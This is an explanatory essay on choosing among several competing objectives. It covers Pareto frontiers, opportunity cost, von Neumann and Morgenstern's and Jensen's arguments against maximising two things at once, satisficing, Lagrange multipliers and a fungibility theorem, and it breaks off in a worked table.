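# Opportunity costs between several objectives, and why pursuing them tends toward satisficing

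## Options, objectives and what it means to maximise

Economists, philosophers and operations researchers study how an agent should choose when it wants more of several things, for example a career and a family life, that compete for the same time, money or effort. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a household or a firm. An agent might look for the best available choice, or it might settle for one that gives it enough of everything, which decision theorists call satisficing.

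Goldin (2023), in *Gender pay gap?*, writes about American women with college degrees, who generally want success in both career and family. Both wishes have grown. Almost 80 percent of those in their mid-to-late forties have had a child, compared with 73 percent of women in their mid-forties fifteen years earlier, and the share taking the highest professional degrees rose more than fourfold in the four decades before the Great Recession. But a parent who is on call at home cannot also be on call at the office, so couples have to decide who takes each role.

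### Options and objectives

An option is something the agent can choose. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon distinguished the alternatives open to an agent, the outcomes they lead to, and the pay-off, which is the value of each outcome to the agent. When the agent knows what every alternative leads to, we can safely treat alternatives and outcomes as the same thing and describe an option by its results, such as a certain number of hours of free time and a certain amount of money.

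An objective is a measurable variable that the agent wants more of, other things being equal. If the agent wants less of something, such as rent, the objective is the money saved. To maximise is to choose an available option that no other available option beats on some stated measure. This is easy with a single objective. *Even Swaps* (Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, 2020) gives the case of a traveller who wants only to fly from New York to San Francisco as cheaply as possible, and so buys the cheapest ticket. Most travellers also care about the departure time and the airline's safety record, and then "the best flight" has no meaning until somebody specifies how to weigh the three against each other.

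### Dominated options and the frontier

An agent can reject some options without settling that. In CORE Econ's *The feasible set*, part of an economics textbook, a worker called Karim earns €30 an hour and cares only about his free time and his spending. He cannot have twelve hours of free time a day and €450 to spend, because twelve hours of work earn only €360. He can have eighteen hours of free time and €70 to spend, but this would be an odd choice, since his six hours of work earn €180 and he has no use for the money he doesn't spend.

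The odd choice is a dominated option, which means that another available option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The undominated options make up the frontier. Economists also call them Pareto-optimal, after Vilfredo Pareto. Karim's frontier is a straight line made up of all the combinations in which he spends exactly what he earns.

The test is the same with more objectives, but more tedious to apply. In *Making Decisions*, Hilton (2022) borrows an example from Hammond and colleagues, in which a consultant chooses among five offices by commute, access to clients, office services, floor space and rent. His present office, Pierpoint, has the same 700 square feet as Lombard. Lombard has a shorter commute (25 minutes against 30), better access to clients and better services, and it costs $50 a month less, so none of his five criteria favours staying. Hilton also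 eliminates Parkway, but here he applies the test a little loosely. Montana matches or beats Parkway on everything except rent, where Parkway is $50 cheaper, so Parkway survives under the strict definition.

The test is attractive because the agent needs to know little about its own preferences. As MacCrimmon (1968) points out in *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, the agent only has to say which of two values it prefers on each objective, not by how much or which objectives matter most. The result is weak, however, because the test usually leaves several options, as it does for the consultant, who still has four of the five offices to choose from.

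### Opportunity cost and diminishing returns

The opportunity cost of a choice is the best alternative the agent gives up by making it. On the frontier between two objectives, it is the amount of one that the agent loses to get one more unit of the other. For Karim, an extra hour of free time means giving up €30 of spending. Off the frontier, an agent can gain more of one objective without losing any of the other. From his choice of eighteen hours of free time and €70, Karim can have another €110 and keep all eighteen hours.

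Each hour has the same opportunity cost for Karim because his wage is flat. In many other cases the opportunity cost changes, usually because of diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort or of a good adds less than the one before. *Production of More Than One Product*, a chapter of a textbook on agricultural economics, describes a hypothetical farmer dividing ten units of inputs, such as seed and fertiliser, between corn and soybeans. The first unit used on corn adds 45 bushels and the tenth adds one. A farmer who has put everything into corn can therefore move one unit to soybeans, losing one bushel of corn and gaining ten of soybeans. With diminishing returns, the frontier bows outward on a graph. With constant returns it is straight, like Karim's, and with increasing returns it bends inward.

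Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, found in records of munition workers that diminishing returns to hours of work set in late. According to the figures in Quartz's *You really can work longer hours without killing your productivity*, output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 a week, then more and more slowly until it peaked at about 63. Workers who put in 70 hours produced about as much as those who put in 56.

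Pay can even rise more than proportionally with hours worked. Goldin calls some jobs "greedy" because people who give up their evenings and weekends earn more per hour, not just more in total. Diminishing returns are still a reasonable default, but they may well not hold for the career half of the opening question.

### The hours example

In a simple invented example, an agent has 100 hours to divide among its objectives, and h hours spent on one objective yield 10√h units of it. The first hour yields 10 units, the second about 4, and the hundredth about half a unit. Textbooks often use a square root in such examples. In CORE Econ's *Marginal rate of transformation*, one curve gives a student's exam grade as 20.4 times the square root of the daily hours of study.

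If the agent has one objective, it spends all its hours there and reaches 10√100 = 100 units.

Now give it two objectives, and write x and y for the amounts it gets of each. If h hours go to the first, 100 − h are left for the second:

x = 10√h, so x² = 100h

y = 10√(100 − h), so y² = 10,000 − 100h

Adding the two lines removes h and leaves the frontier:

x² + y² = 10,000

This is a quarter of a circle of radius 100, since neither amount can be negative. Some points on it:

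| Hours on the first | Hours on the second | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 99.5 | 10 |
| 64 | 36 | 80 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| 36 | 64 | 60 | 80 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

An agent that leaves hours unused ends up inside the circle. If it spends 64 hours on the first objective, 16 on the second and wastes the other 20, it gets (80, 40), which (80, 60) dominates.

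The even split gives the agent about 71 percent of what it could have had of each objective alone, but the figure is that high only because the example uses a square root. If every hour yielded one unit, a hundred hours on one objective would still give 100, but the even split would give only 50 of each. If returns increased, with h hours yielding h²/100 units (a crude model of greedy work), a hundred hours would again give 100, and the even split would give 25 of each. Whether a conclusion from the hours example applies to a real career therefore depends on which of these cases the career resembles.

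### Three things called maximising

People use the word "maximise" for at least three different things, and in the hours example they lead to different choices.

One sense of maximising is getting the most of a single variable. An agent that maximises x in this sense spends all 100 hours on it and ends up at (100, 0). The traveller who buys the cheapest ticket is also maximising in this sense.

Maximising can also mean getting the most of an aggregate objective, a single number computed from several objectives, such as a weighted sum. If the number is x + y, the best option is the even split, which totals 141.4, compared with 140 for (80, 60) and 100 for (100, 0). If x counts double, so that the number is 2x + y, the agent does best with 80 hours on the first objective and 20 on the second, which gives it about 89 and 45 units. In both cases the agent is fully maximising, even though it gets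 less than 100 units of each variable. Wives in the decades before 1970 are a real example. Goldin writes that they often "sacrificed their careers to optimize the family's well-being", which meant giving up a great deal of one variable for the sake of a total.

The hard part is combining several objectives into one total. An agent with an aggregate objective can judge, for any two outcomes, whether one is better or they are equally good. Simon doubted that people can generally do this. Someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige has four values with no common denominator and no given weights for combining them.

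The last and weakest sense of maximising is never choosing a dominated option. Every row of the table qualifies, including the two extreme ones, but (80, 40) does not. In *Reason and Justice*, the philosopher and economist Amartya Sen (2016) calls an option "optimal" if it is at least as good as every other, and "maximal" if no other is better. If the agent has no weights, neither (80, 60) nor (60, 80) is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other on both objectives. Both are maximal, because no available option is better than either of them.

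In Sen's own example, Ashraf can prevent either the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh or the killing of a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. After reasoning as far as he can, he neither ranks one above the other nor judges them equally bad. Sen holds that Ashraf can still reasonably prevent either one, so long as he has no better option. An agent that waited until it found an optimal option would be like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better. When an agent can rank every pair of options consistently, as it can when each option has a single score, the maximal and optimal options are the same, which is probably why so many writers treat the two words as synonyms.

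The second sense implies the third if every weight is positive, because an option that dominates another also has the higher total. The third does not imply the second. An agent might choose (80, 60) today and (60, 80) tomorrow from the same options without ever choosing a dominated one, yet no fixed pair of weights would lead it to both choices.

Much disagreement about careers and families arises because people use "maximise" in these different senses. One person says that nobody can maximise both, and another replies that sensible people always maximise. Both can be right, because the first usually means getting the most of each variable, and the second usually means getting the most of some total, such as well-being over a whole life.

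A satisficer, in the sense that goes back to Simon, sets an aspiration level for each objective, which is the amount it treats as enough. It accepts an option because that option meets those levels, whether or not a better one exists. If 55 units of each are enough, it may stop at (80, 60) or (60, 80). It may even stop at (60, 60) with 28 hours left over, which a maximiser in any of the three senses would refuse.

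This leaves three questions. Can an agent ever maximise two variables at once? When it cannot, how much does pursuing each objective reduce what it can achieve on the others? And is settling for enough of each an alternative to maximising, or does maximising several objectives lead to it anyway?

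## Whether two variables can be maximised at once

An agent can maximise two variables at once only if one of its available options gives it the most of both. Let f(a) and g(a) be the amounts of two objectives that an option a yields. Any available option that has both the highest f and the highest g, including ties, is a joint maximum, and the agent can maximise both objectives by choosing it.

If the frontier has more than one point, no joint maximum exists. A joint maximum would dominate every option that yields different amounts, so the frontier would be a single point.

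The hours example fails the check because its frontier is a quarter circle. The amount x reaches 100 only if the agent spends all 100 hours on the first objective, and y reaches 100 only if it spends all of them on the second, so reaching (100, 100) would take 200 hours. Moving an hour between the objectives raises one amount and lowers the other.

### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's objection

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made the best-known statement of this point in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that founded game theory. They wrote that a guiding principle cannot require maximising two or more functions at once. Such a principle, "taken literally, is self-contradictory", because in general one function will not have its maximum where the other does.

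Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave two examples of conflicting instructions to a firm, to get maximum prices at maximum turnover and to get maximum revenue at minimum outlay. Suppose a shop sells 100 − p units a day when it charges p euros. At €90 it sells 10 units and at €10 it sells 90, so the highest price and the highest sales are at opposite ends of the range. The shop would spend the least by closing, but then it would have no revenue. An owner who asks for maximum revenue at minimum outlay may well mean something sensible, such as maximising revenue minus outlay, but that is a single function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked only that people who mean an order of importance or a weighted average should state it.

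Von Neumann and Morgenstern criticised the slogan that society should aim at "the greatest possible good for the greatest possible number" while comparing Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, with a participant in an exchange economy. Crusoe controls everything that affects his result apart from nature, so he has an ordinary maximum problem. Each participant in an exchange economy also wants the best result, but that result depends partly on what the others do, and they want something else. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called this a "peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems". There is no order of importance or weighted average to settle the conflict, because different people want the different maxima.

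The same mathematics applies to a single agent with several objectives, because the functions are the same whether one person or two people care about them. The strategic difficulty doesn't carry over, because a single agent controls all the hours and can use an order of importance or a set of weights if it has them. But von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that Crusoe has already combined his wants into one result, and they don't explain what he should do if he hasn't. Couples like those Goldin describes partly face both problems, because two people with partly different interests are dividing up the same evenings.

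The biologist Garrett Hardin made the point famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), an essay on population. He argued that the greatest good for the greatest number is unattainable for two reasons, "each sufficient by itself". The first, for which he cited von Neumann and Morgenstern, was that it is mathematically impossible to maximise two variables at the same time. The second was biological. A person needs about 1,600 kilocalories a day to stay alive, and any work or enjoyment takes more. Because the supply of energy is finite, the largest possible population is one in which nobody has any to spare for sport, music or a good meal.

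Hardin's biological reason is better than his mathematical one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had written "in general", and Hardin left out that qualification. Without it the mathematical claim is false, because some pairs of variables do have a joint maximum. Showing that population and well-being cannot both be maximised requires a fact about those two variables, and the argument about calories provides one.

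### When a joint maximum exists

One exception arises when one variable is an increasing function of the other. A runner who finishes a ten-kilometre race in the least possible time also achieves the highest possible average speed, because speed is distance divided by time. This holds whatever options are available, but only because the runner has one objective and two ways of measuring it.

Variables that share no resource can also have a joint maximum. Suppose a charity holds two gifts, one restricted to repairing a library roof and the other to scholarships. It can do as much as possible for both the roof and the students, because a euro withheld from the roof could not pay for a scholarship. In the hours example, the equivalent would be 100 hours that the agent can use only for the first objective and another 100 only for the second. The available outcomes would then fill a square rather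 than a quarter circle, including the corner (100, 100). Such cases are probably rarer than they look. The charity's two projects have separate funds, but they share the time of the director who has to supervise both.

Finally, one option may happen to be best for both variables. In Hilton's example of the consultant and the offices, Lombard dominates Pierpoint. If these were the only two offices on the market, Lombard would maximise all five objectives, although none of the five is a function of another. With all five offices on the market, four are undominated, so no office maximises all five objectives.

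The chance that one option is best on every objective falls quickly as objectives are added. If an agent has n options and k objectives, and the rankings on the different objectives are unrelated, the chance is 1/n^(k−1). With five options, that is one in five for two objectives and one in 625 for five. Real rankings are rarely unrelated. The chance is higher when the objectives tend to go together, as good health and energy do, and lower when they draw on the same budget.

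### Strict priority

An agent that cannot maximise two objectives at once might still give one of them strict priority, which is the extreme form of von Neumann and Morgenstern's order of importance. It finds the options with the most of the first objective and, if several tie, picks the one with the most of the second. Economists call this a lexicographic ordering because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first.

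This always leads to an undominated option, but it hardly amounts to pursuing two objectives. In the hours example, only one division of the hours gives x = 100, so there is no tie to break and the agent ends up at (100, 0). It could gain 10 units of y by moving a single hour and giving up half a unit of x, but it would refuse even if the loss were a millionth of a unit. The second objective has more influence when the first comes in coarse steps. A traveller who cares first about the fare and then about the departure time will often find two flights at the same fare and choose between them by time. When the first objective varies continuously, exact ties are so rare that the second has almost no effect on the choice.

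An agent that follows strict priority can rank any two outcomes, but if both amounts can vary continuously and independently, no single number V computed from x and y reproduces the ranking. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed this out in 1954. Suppose such a V existed. For any given x, the agent prefers one unit of y to none, so there is a gap between V(x, 0) and V(x, 1). A larger x outranks any amount of y, so the gaps for different values of x cannot overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every value of x would have its own fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions. With a finite list of options, a suitable V does exist, because the agent can number the options from worst to best and use those numbers as scores.

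### Jensen's argument for a single objective

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a certain instruction makes no sense. The financial economist Michael Jensen drew a much stronger conclusion from the same mathematics, which is that an agent cannot act purposefully at all without a single objective. Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, was writing about company managers, but his argument has the same form for anyone with several goals:

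1. Nobody can maximise in more than one dimension at once, unless the dimensions are monotone transformations of one another, meaning that they always rise and fall together.
2. A manager whose instructions are to maximise profits, market share and growth will therefore face trade-offs that the instructions do not settle.
3. A manager who has no way to settle trade-offs has, in Jensen's words, "no way to make a reasoned decision".
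4. So purposeful behaviour requires a single-valued objective, V = f(x, y, ...), which turns the amounts of all the different things into one number.

Jensen's main example is a firm that wants both profit this year and market share. It can gain share by cutting prices or advertising more, which raises profit up to a point and then lowers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a share of s percent brings a profit of 4s − s²/20 million dollars. Profit is $60 million at a share of 20 percent, peaks at $80 million at 40 percent, and falls back to $60 million at 60 percent. Below 40 percent the two goals do not conflict, and the manager should expand. Above it, each further point of share reduces profit, and "maximise both" gives her no reason to stop at one share rather than another. If the owners tell her that a point of share is worth $1 million to them, she can maximise V = 4s − s²/20 +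 s, which gives a share of 50 percent and a profit of $75 million.

Jensen also argues that V should be the long-run market value of the firm. He appeals to two centuries of economics, which imply that social welfare is highest when every firm maximises its total market value, provided there are no monopolies and no externalities (costs or benefits that fall on outsiders). Advocates of stakeholder theory disagree, and hold that managers should take account of everyone with a stake in the firm, including employees, customers and communities. According to Jensen, they refuse to specify the trade-offs, which leaves managers unaccountable and helps to explain why so many managers like the theory. His choice of V is separate from the four steps, since one could agree that a firm needs a single V and still want it to include the welfare of the employees.

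The opening step needs a small correction. Jensen's "unless" clause covers the runner's time and speed, but not the charity's two gifts or a market with only two offices. Two variables have a joint maximum in every possible set of options only if they never rank two options in opposite ways. If one variable is higher for option a and the other is higher for option b, an agent choosing between just a and b cannot maximise both. For a manager whose options change every month, this condition is close enough to Jensen's that the correction barely weakens the argument.

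### The evidence from Dutch firms

Jensen cited a study of Dutch companies as the first formal test of the idea that multiple objectives handicap firms. Cools and van Praag (2001) summarised their results in a Dutch economics magazine, in *Meerdere doelstellingen is geen doelstelling* ("several objectives is no objective"). They counted every objective in the annual reports of about 80 of the largest Dutch companies for 1993 and 1997, from a contribution to a better environment to a 15 percent annual rise in the return on capital. They looked for a relation between these counts and the returns on the companies' shares, controlling for industry, size, risk and a few other factors.

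The average company listed 21 objectives in its 1997 report, and only about two of them were quantified. In both years, companies that published exactly one quantified objective had higher returns than the rest. The number of unquantified objectives made no difference to returns.

This supports Jensen less than it seems to, because hardly any of the companies had a single objective in his sense. The study compares companies that publish one target figure with companies that publish none or several. The 20 companies with exactly one quantified objective in 1997 listed 21 objectives each on average, the same as the whole sample. The better-performing half of the sample listed more objectives in total than the other half (23 against 17), although fewer of them were quantified. For 85 percent of the companies with one figure, that figure was an accounting measure such as profit, and market value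 rarely appeared.

The relation is also weak. Adding the single target to the 1997 regression raised the share of variation explained from 10 to 14 percent. The correlation does not establish causation either, since a company that is doing well may find it easier to commit publicly to one figure. Cools and van Praag also surveyed finance directors and found a similar relation for targets that firms used internally, but fewer than half the directors replied.

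Cools and van Praag explain the result in terms of accountability. A manager who misses two targets out of six can point to the four he met, and the more targets he has, the easier it is to hide his failures. That is a plausible reason for a board to give a manager only one target. It is a weaker reason for an agent that answers to nobody to set itself only one, because such an agent can hide its failures from no one, except perhaps itself. Cools and van Praag also describe an argument against using a single target even for managers: economists who study pay contracts hold that a contract should include any measure that cheaply adds information about the manager's effort.

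### Choosing without a single measure

Critics of Jensen mostly accept that managers cannot maximise everything, but deny that managers need a single measure to make decisions. Hsieh (2007), in *Maximization, Incomparability, and Managerial Choice*, starts from a standard of rationality he finds in Jensen, that a choice is justified only if the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative. Hsieh argues that managers can meet this standard while respecting considerations other than market value, and proposes three ways to do so.

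A manager can treat some considerations as constraints. She might rule out every supplier that employs children and then maximise market value among the rest. In the hours example, an agent that insists on at least 60 units of x and otherwise wants as much y as possible will choose (60, 80). Cools and van Praag, who side with Jensen, also grant that a firm can set a minimum level for each goal. A manager can also set priorities, which work like the lexicographic ordering when they are strict.

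Hsieh's remaining proposal is to allow for "clumpy" values, which sort options into broad grades and make no distinction within a grade, just as a university may give the same class of degree for 62 percent and 67 percent. If two factories are both decent places to work, neither is better in that respect, even if one has a slightly nicer canteen. Clumpy values produce many more ties than continuous ones, which makes priorities far less extreme. A manager can put decent working conditions first and still let market value decide most questions, because most of the suppliers she considers will be in the same grade.

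These proposals refute the claim that a manager who cares about several things cannot make a reasoned decision. They less clearly refute the need for a single-valued objective. Jensen could reply that a constraint is just a peculiar kind of V, one that equals market value if the supplier employs no children and is hugely negative if it does. With a finite list of options, any complete and consistent ranking can be written as a V in this way. But if every consistent rule counts as a single-valued objective, then a stakeholder theorist with a list of constraints and priorities has one too, and Jensen's conclusion no longer favours market value or any other simple measure. It only requires people to state their trade-offs, which is all that von Neumann and Morgenstern had asked for.

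Rogge (2020), in *Bringing Corporate Governance Down to Earth*, makes a more radical objection. He holds that managers cannot maximise even a single value except in rare circumstances, and so have no duty to, since nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The sale of a company may be one such circumstance. In the Revlon case of 1986, a Delaware court held that the board's duty had changed from preserving the company to getting the most for its stockholders. In other circumstances, Rogge thinks managers should consult a dashboard of indicators and not just a speedometer. He borrows Sen's distinction between culmination outcomes, which are end results alone, and comprehensive outcomes, which also include how the results came about.

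The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle the matter, because someone could in principle score comprehensive outcomes too. A manager who cares about how she closes a factory, as well as what the closure saves, might still weigh the two consistently. Impossibility is a stronger objection to the word "maximise" than to the single measure. Jensen himself sometimes writes of "value seeking" instead of value maximising. A value seeker only has to judge which of the available strategies is likely to be worth more, not find the best of all possible strategies, which no manager could identify anyway. This gives up the maximum but keeps V, so it avoids the objection that managers are not calculating machines. It doesn't help a manager who cannot say how much a community's welfare is worth in terms of profit.

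Sen's Ashraf is in that position, since he could not rank the loss of Nineveh against the loss of a thousand lives. So is anyone comparing jobs whose merits have, as Simon put it, no common denominator. Ashraf has no V, not even a complicated one, yet Sen holds that he can reasonably choose either option. Jensen would presumably reply that Ashraf's reasons don't settle the decision. That is true, but it seems a poor ground for calling the decision purposeless, because Ashraf knows what he is trying to save and why.

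A better argument for the single measure comes from considering several choices together. Suppose the agent in the hours example has two weeks, each with 100 hours, and cares only about its total of each objective. Without weights, it picks (80, 60) in the first week and (60, 80) in the second. Neither choice is dominated, but together they come to (140, 140), while two even splits would have come to about (141.4, 141.4). The agent lost some of both objectives because it traded x for y at different rates in the two weeks. *A fungibility theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that, under certain assumptions, an agent with several values can adopt some weighted sum of them and get more of what it values without sacrificing any of it.

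Outside the exceptions, then, two variables cannot both be maximised, but it doesn't follow that an agent needs an aggregate objective. The two-week example shows that an agent whose results add up over time should trade at a steady rate. It doesn't show that the agent must have had a rate in mind beforehand, or that one rate is more reasonable than another. Two weeks at (80, 60) would also be undominated, and so would two weeks at (60, 80). An agent with no view about the relative importance of x and y could pick one of these arbitrarily, as Ashraf might, and keep to it. A choice made only once, like Ashraf's, can't be inconsistent with a later one.

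## What more of one objective costs in another

An agent that wants to trade x for y at a steady rate needs to know which rates are possible. In the hours example, the frontier is x² + y² = 10,000. If the agent raises x by a small amount d, x² rises by about 2xd. To stay on the frontier, y² has to fall by the same amount, so y falls by about (x/y)d. The agent therefore gives up about x/y units of y for each extra unit of x. This rate is the opportunity cost of x, and it equals the slope of the frontier, ignoring the minus sign.

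| x | y | Cost of one more unit of x, in units of y |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 60 | 1.33 |
| 90 | 43.6 | 2.1 |
| 95 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| 99 | 14.1 | 7.0 |

These rates are exact only for very small steps. Going from 60 to 61 units of x reduces y by 0.76 units, close to the figure in the table, but going from 99 to 100 reduces y by all the remaining 14.1 units, because the rate rises during the step.

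CORE Econ calls the same slope the marginal rate of transformation and calculates it for a student whose grade depends on the square root of study time. An extra hour of free time lowers the grade by about 2.5 points if the student is studying sixteen hours a day, and by about 5 if the student is studying four. Only studying has diminishing returns here, because each hour not spent studying adds exactly one hour of free time. In the hours example both objectives have diminishing returns, so the slope changes faster.

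### Why the last units are the dearest

Suppose the agent stops at 95 units of x instead of 100. That takes 90.25 hours, and the remaining 9.75 hours yield 31 units of y. By giving up a twentieth of its maximum x, the agent gets almost a third of its maximum y. Stopping at 99 frees only two hours, which still yield 14 units of y.

This is because, at (95, 31.2), another hour adds about half a unit of x but 1.6 units of y.

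OpenStax's *The Production Possibilities Frontier and Social Choices*, a section of an economics textbook, describes a society choosing between healthcare and education. If all its resources went to healthcare, children would see a doctor every day and never go to school, and moving a little money to schools would hardly affect anyone's health. If nearly all its resources went to education, expanding education further would mean turning the last few doctors into science teachers and the last emergency rooms into kindergartens, with a large loss of health for a small gain in education. Economists call this pattern the law of increasing opportunity cost. It arises here partly because some resources suit one purpose better than another, as doctors suit healthcare better than teaching. The agent's hours in the earlier example are all alike, so its opportunity costs rise only because of diminishing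 returns.

This "law" depends on the assumption of diminishing returns. If every hour yielded one unit of either objective, each unit of x would mean giving up one unit of y, and stopping at 95 units of x would leave time for 5 units of y. With increasing returns, where h hours yield h²/100 units, 95 units of x take about 97.5 hours, and the remaining 2.5 hours yield 0.06 units of y. The last units of x then require giving up the least y, so an agent that stops at 95 gives up 5 units of x for almost no y. People in what Goldin calls greedy jobs may be closer to this case than to the square-root case.

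The square root also exaggerates in the other direction, because the first minutes spent on y are so productive that the opportunity cost of x grows without limit as x approaches 100. With milder diminishing returns, the last units of x would still have the highest opportunity cost, but it would be finite. The farmer with corn and soybeans gives up ten bushels of soybeans for the last bushel of corn.

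### The price of a minimum requirement

The same cost appears in a different problem, where an agent requires at least 60 units of x and puts its remaining hours into y. It ends up at (60, 80). Lowering the requirement to 59 units would let it have 80.74 units of y, and for very small changes it gains 0.75 units of y for each unit of x it gives up. This rate is called the Lagrange multiplier of the requirement.

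Lagrange's method is to replace a requirement with a price. Nobody forbids the agent to go below 60. Instead, it earns a credit of λ units of y for each unit of x above 60, pays λ for each unit below, and maximises

y + λ(x − 60)

over the whole frontier. If λ is zero, the agent has no reason to produce any x and ends up at (0, 100). If λ is 2, it goes to about (89, 45), which is far more x than the requirement demanded. The multiplier is the value of λ at which the agent chooses 60 of its own accord. Since another unit of x earns λ and costs x/y, the agent stops where the two are equal, and at (60, 80) this means λ = 0.75.

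A requirement that the agent would have met anyway has a multiplier of zero. An agent that maximises x + y gets 70.7 units of each, so requiring at least 60 units of x doesn't change its choice.

The multiplier is useful even to people who dislike valuing one thing they care about in terms of another. Someone who has always insisted on 95 units of x may want to reconsider on learning that the last unit requires giving up three units of y. Even if they still insist on 95, they will know how much y they are giving up for that last unit.

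### The price in a weighted sum

An agent that maximises a weighted sum ax + by gains ad from a small extra amount d of x and loses b(x/y)d from the y it gives up. It can improve the sum by moving along the frontier until the gain and loss are equal, which happens where x/y = a/b. With weights of 3 and 4, it chooses (60, 80), for a total of 500. The even split would give 495, and (80, 60) would give 480. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so weights of 30 and 40 would lead to the same choice.

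An agent with weights of 3 and 4 therefore chooses the same point as an agent that insists on 60 units of x, and an observer who saw only this choice could not tell them apart. In *A Methodological Guide to Multiobjective Optimization*, Wierzbicki (1979) describes weights as a kind of Lagrange multiplier and notes that an analyst who has found the best option under a set of minimum levels can often work out the corresponding weights afterwards.

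When the number of hours changes, the agent with weights adjusts both amounts but keeps the same marginal trade-off between x and y, while the agent with the requirement keeps x at 60 and lets the trade-off change. With 400 hours, the frontier is a quarter circle of radius 200. The agent with weights doubles both amounts, to (120, 160). The agent with the requirement still takes 60 units of x and spends the remaining hours on y, which yields 191 units, and the multiplier falls from 0.75 to 0.31. With only 36 hours, the agent with weights takes (36, 48), and the agent with the requirement spends every hour on x and gets (60, 0).

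Wierzbicki thought that people find amounts much easier to state than weights. People who don't know the available outcomes well will find it hard to predict which one a given set of weights will select. A small change in the weights can also change the selected outcome completely. If every hour yields one unit of x or y, so that the frontier is the straight line x + y = 100, an agent that weights x at 101 and y at 100 chooses (100, 0), while one that weights x at 100 and y at 101 chooses (0, 100). Equal weights make every point on the line a tie. No weights single out (60, 40), but an agent that requires 60 units of x and then maximises y reaches it directly.

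Sometimes the agent should want the jump. *A fungibility theorem* includes the advice that donors should not split their giving among charities. A few hundred euros hardly change how much good the next euro does at either of two large charities, so a small donor's frontier is almost straight, and the donor does the most good by giving everything to the better one. This assumes that the donor cares only about the good the money does.

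In other cases the weights should vary. Karim, the worker who earns €30 an hour, also has a straight frontier, and with fixed weights he would usually work either all day or not at all. In CORE Econ's *Doing the best you can*, he is indifferent between 12 hours of free time with €360 to spend and 21 hours with €90, but he prefers 17 hours with €210 to both. When he has little free time, he would pay more than €30 for another hour of it, and when he has a lot, he would pay less. He does best where he would pay exactly €30 for another hour.

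### The fungibility theorem

Every point on the quarter circle maximises some weighted sum. *A fungibility theorem*, by the LessWrong writer Nisan, covers when this holds in general. The mathematics was not new. Nisan credits an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong and notes that economists have virtually the same theorem about markets. Nisan was interested in the theorem as advice for someone who cares about several things, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare and the survival of civilisation, and has never decided how to weigh them.

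The argument needs several assumptions. The agent can put a number on each thing it values, and when only one of them is at stake, it wants the highest expected amount (the average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities). These expected amounts are finite. The agent chooses a whole policy at once, a plan for how to respond to anything it might observe for the rest of its life, and it can commit to it. It can do all the necessary calculations. It can also choose any mixture of two available policies by drawing lots today to decide which one to follow.

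Given all this, any undominated policy maximises a weighted sum of the agent's values, with no negative weights. *Proof of fungibility theorem* contains the argument for any finite list of values. With two values, it is easy to follow on a graph:

1. Mark a point for each policy, showing the expected amounts of x and y. Since the agent can mix policies, the straight line between any two of these points consists of available points too, so the available region has no dents or holes.
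2. Pick an undominated point, say (60, 80). Everything above it, to the right of it, or both is better, so none of that is available.
3. The available region and the better region touch only at (60, 80), and neither has a dent. A straight line can therefore run between them, through the point. It can't slope upwards, because then it would cut into the better region.
4. In the hours example, this line is 3x + 4y = 500. Every point on it has the same weighted total, and every available point lies on it or below it, so no available policy has a higher total than (60, 80).

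The slope of the separating line gives the weights, which is why Diffractor stresses the proof in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, another LessWrong post. If several people have agreed on an outcome, one can work backwards from it to find how much weight each of them received, even if nobody mentioned weights during the bargaining.

Nisan reads the ratio of two weights as a price. An hour of a person's time should be worth the same number of dollars to them whether they are choosing a flight or considering hiring a cleaner. The agent in the two-week example broke this rule. At (80, 60) it gave up 1.33 units of y for its last unit of x, but the following week, at (60, 80), it refused to give up more than 0.75.

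It follows that a policy that maximises no weighted sum is dominated. There may be no undominated policy, for example if the agent can get any amount below 100 but never 100 itself. *Proof of fungibility theorem* rules this out by also assuming that the available region is bounded and includes its boundary.

The theorem also allows weights of zero, which the agent needs at the ends of the frontier. To choose (100, 0), it must give y no weight, because any positive weight makes the first few minutes spent on y worthwhile. But zero weights can lead to waste. If x could use only 36 of the agent's hours, an agent that gave y no weight would have no reason to use the other 64, and it might settle at (60, 0) when it could have had (60, 80). In *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) found a rule that excludes only the wasteful options. The agent maximises one weighted sum,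 then maximises another among the options that tied, and so on for a finite number of rounds. Weights may be zero in the early rounds, but all must be positive in the last. If the available region has no dents and includes its boundary, the undominated options are exactly those this rule can select. Strict priority for x is a simple case, with all the weight on x in the first round and any positive weights in the second.

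### Objections about beliefs

The commenter Wei Dai objected that a way of choosing can avoid dominated options every time without corresponding to any one set of weights. The agent that insists on 60 units of x is an example. With 100 hours it behaves as if its weights were 3 and 4, and with 400 hours as if they were about 3 and 9.5. Nisan answered that an agent that knows how likely each situation is can make a single choice of policy for all of them, and if that policy is undominated, it corresponds to a single set of weights.

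But which policies are dominated then depends on when the agent asks, as an addendum to *A fungibility theorem* acknowledges. Suppose that on Sunday the agent thinks there is an even chance that hours spent on x will be twice as productive as usual in the coming week, and that it finds out on Monday morning. Compare a policy of always splitting the hours evenly with one of always using weights of 2 and 3:

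| | Even split | Weights of 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | (70.7, 70.7) | (55.5, 83.2) |
| Good week | (141.4, 70.7) | (160, 60) |
| Average, as seen on Sunday | (106.1, 70.7) | (107.7, 71.6) |

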